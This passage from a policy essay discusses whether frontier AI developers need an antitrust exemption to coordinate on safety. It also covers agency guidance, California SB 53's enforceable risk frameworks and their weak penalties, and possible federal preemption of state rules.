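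The main argument for an antitrust exemption is that legal uncertainty already prevents useful cooperation. According to Just Security, company lawyers will not let researchers contact their counterparts at other laboratories about security because the law is too unclear. The companies benefit from saying this, but the risk of triple damages gives their lawyers good reason to be cautious.

Opponents doubt the companies' motives. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and worried that the combination would protect the leading companies from challengers. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.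 The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal antitrust exemption, and several preferred official guidance on what the agencies would allow. One recalled that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that hurt competition. Another argued that Congress might write a rule that technology soon made obsolete, whereas an agency can withdraw guidance that no longer works. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives its view of a specific plan before they carry it out.

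Guidance from federal agencies would probably be enough for joint testing and shared warnings. It is much less useful for a pause, because it covers only what those agencies intend to do, and customers or state governments could still sue. A developer that wants to sign a demanding agreement needs either an antitrust exemption or a law that requires the pause. The law is safer, since a firm that stops because it is legally required to has not conspired with anyone. It would also bind developers outside the agreement, which an exemption cannot do.

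### Holding a company to its own promises

A statute can also make a promise by a single company legally binding. California's SB 53 requires developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a risk framework and comply with it. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

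Each company writes its own framework, so there is no agreement for antitrust law to forbid. Several developers could each promise to pause when a named evaluator reports a dangerous result, and California could then penalise any that failed to pause. Alaga and Schuett recommend that developers make such promises without discussing them first, because prior discussion could make matching promises evidence of an agreement.

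The law still provides only weak enforcement. Even for the smallest company it covers, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, much less than a lead in AI could be worth. A company can also change its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Rivals therefore learn of a weakened promise within a month, and most agreements can survive longer delays in detection than that. But a company that expects the state to enforce its promises has a reason to promise less or to use vaguer terms.

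Congress may replace these state rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft bill that would set federal requirements for transparency, incident reports and independent verification, and would, for three years, block state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. Developers' promises would then keep their legal force only if the federal law also required each company to follow its own framework.
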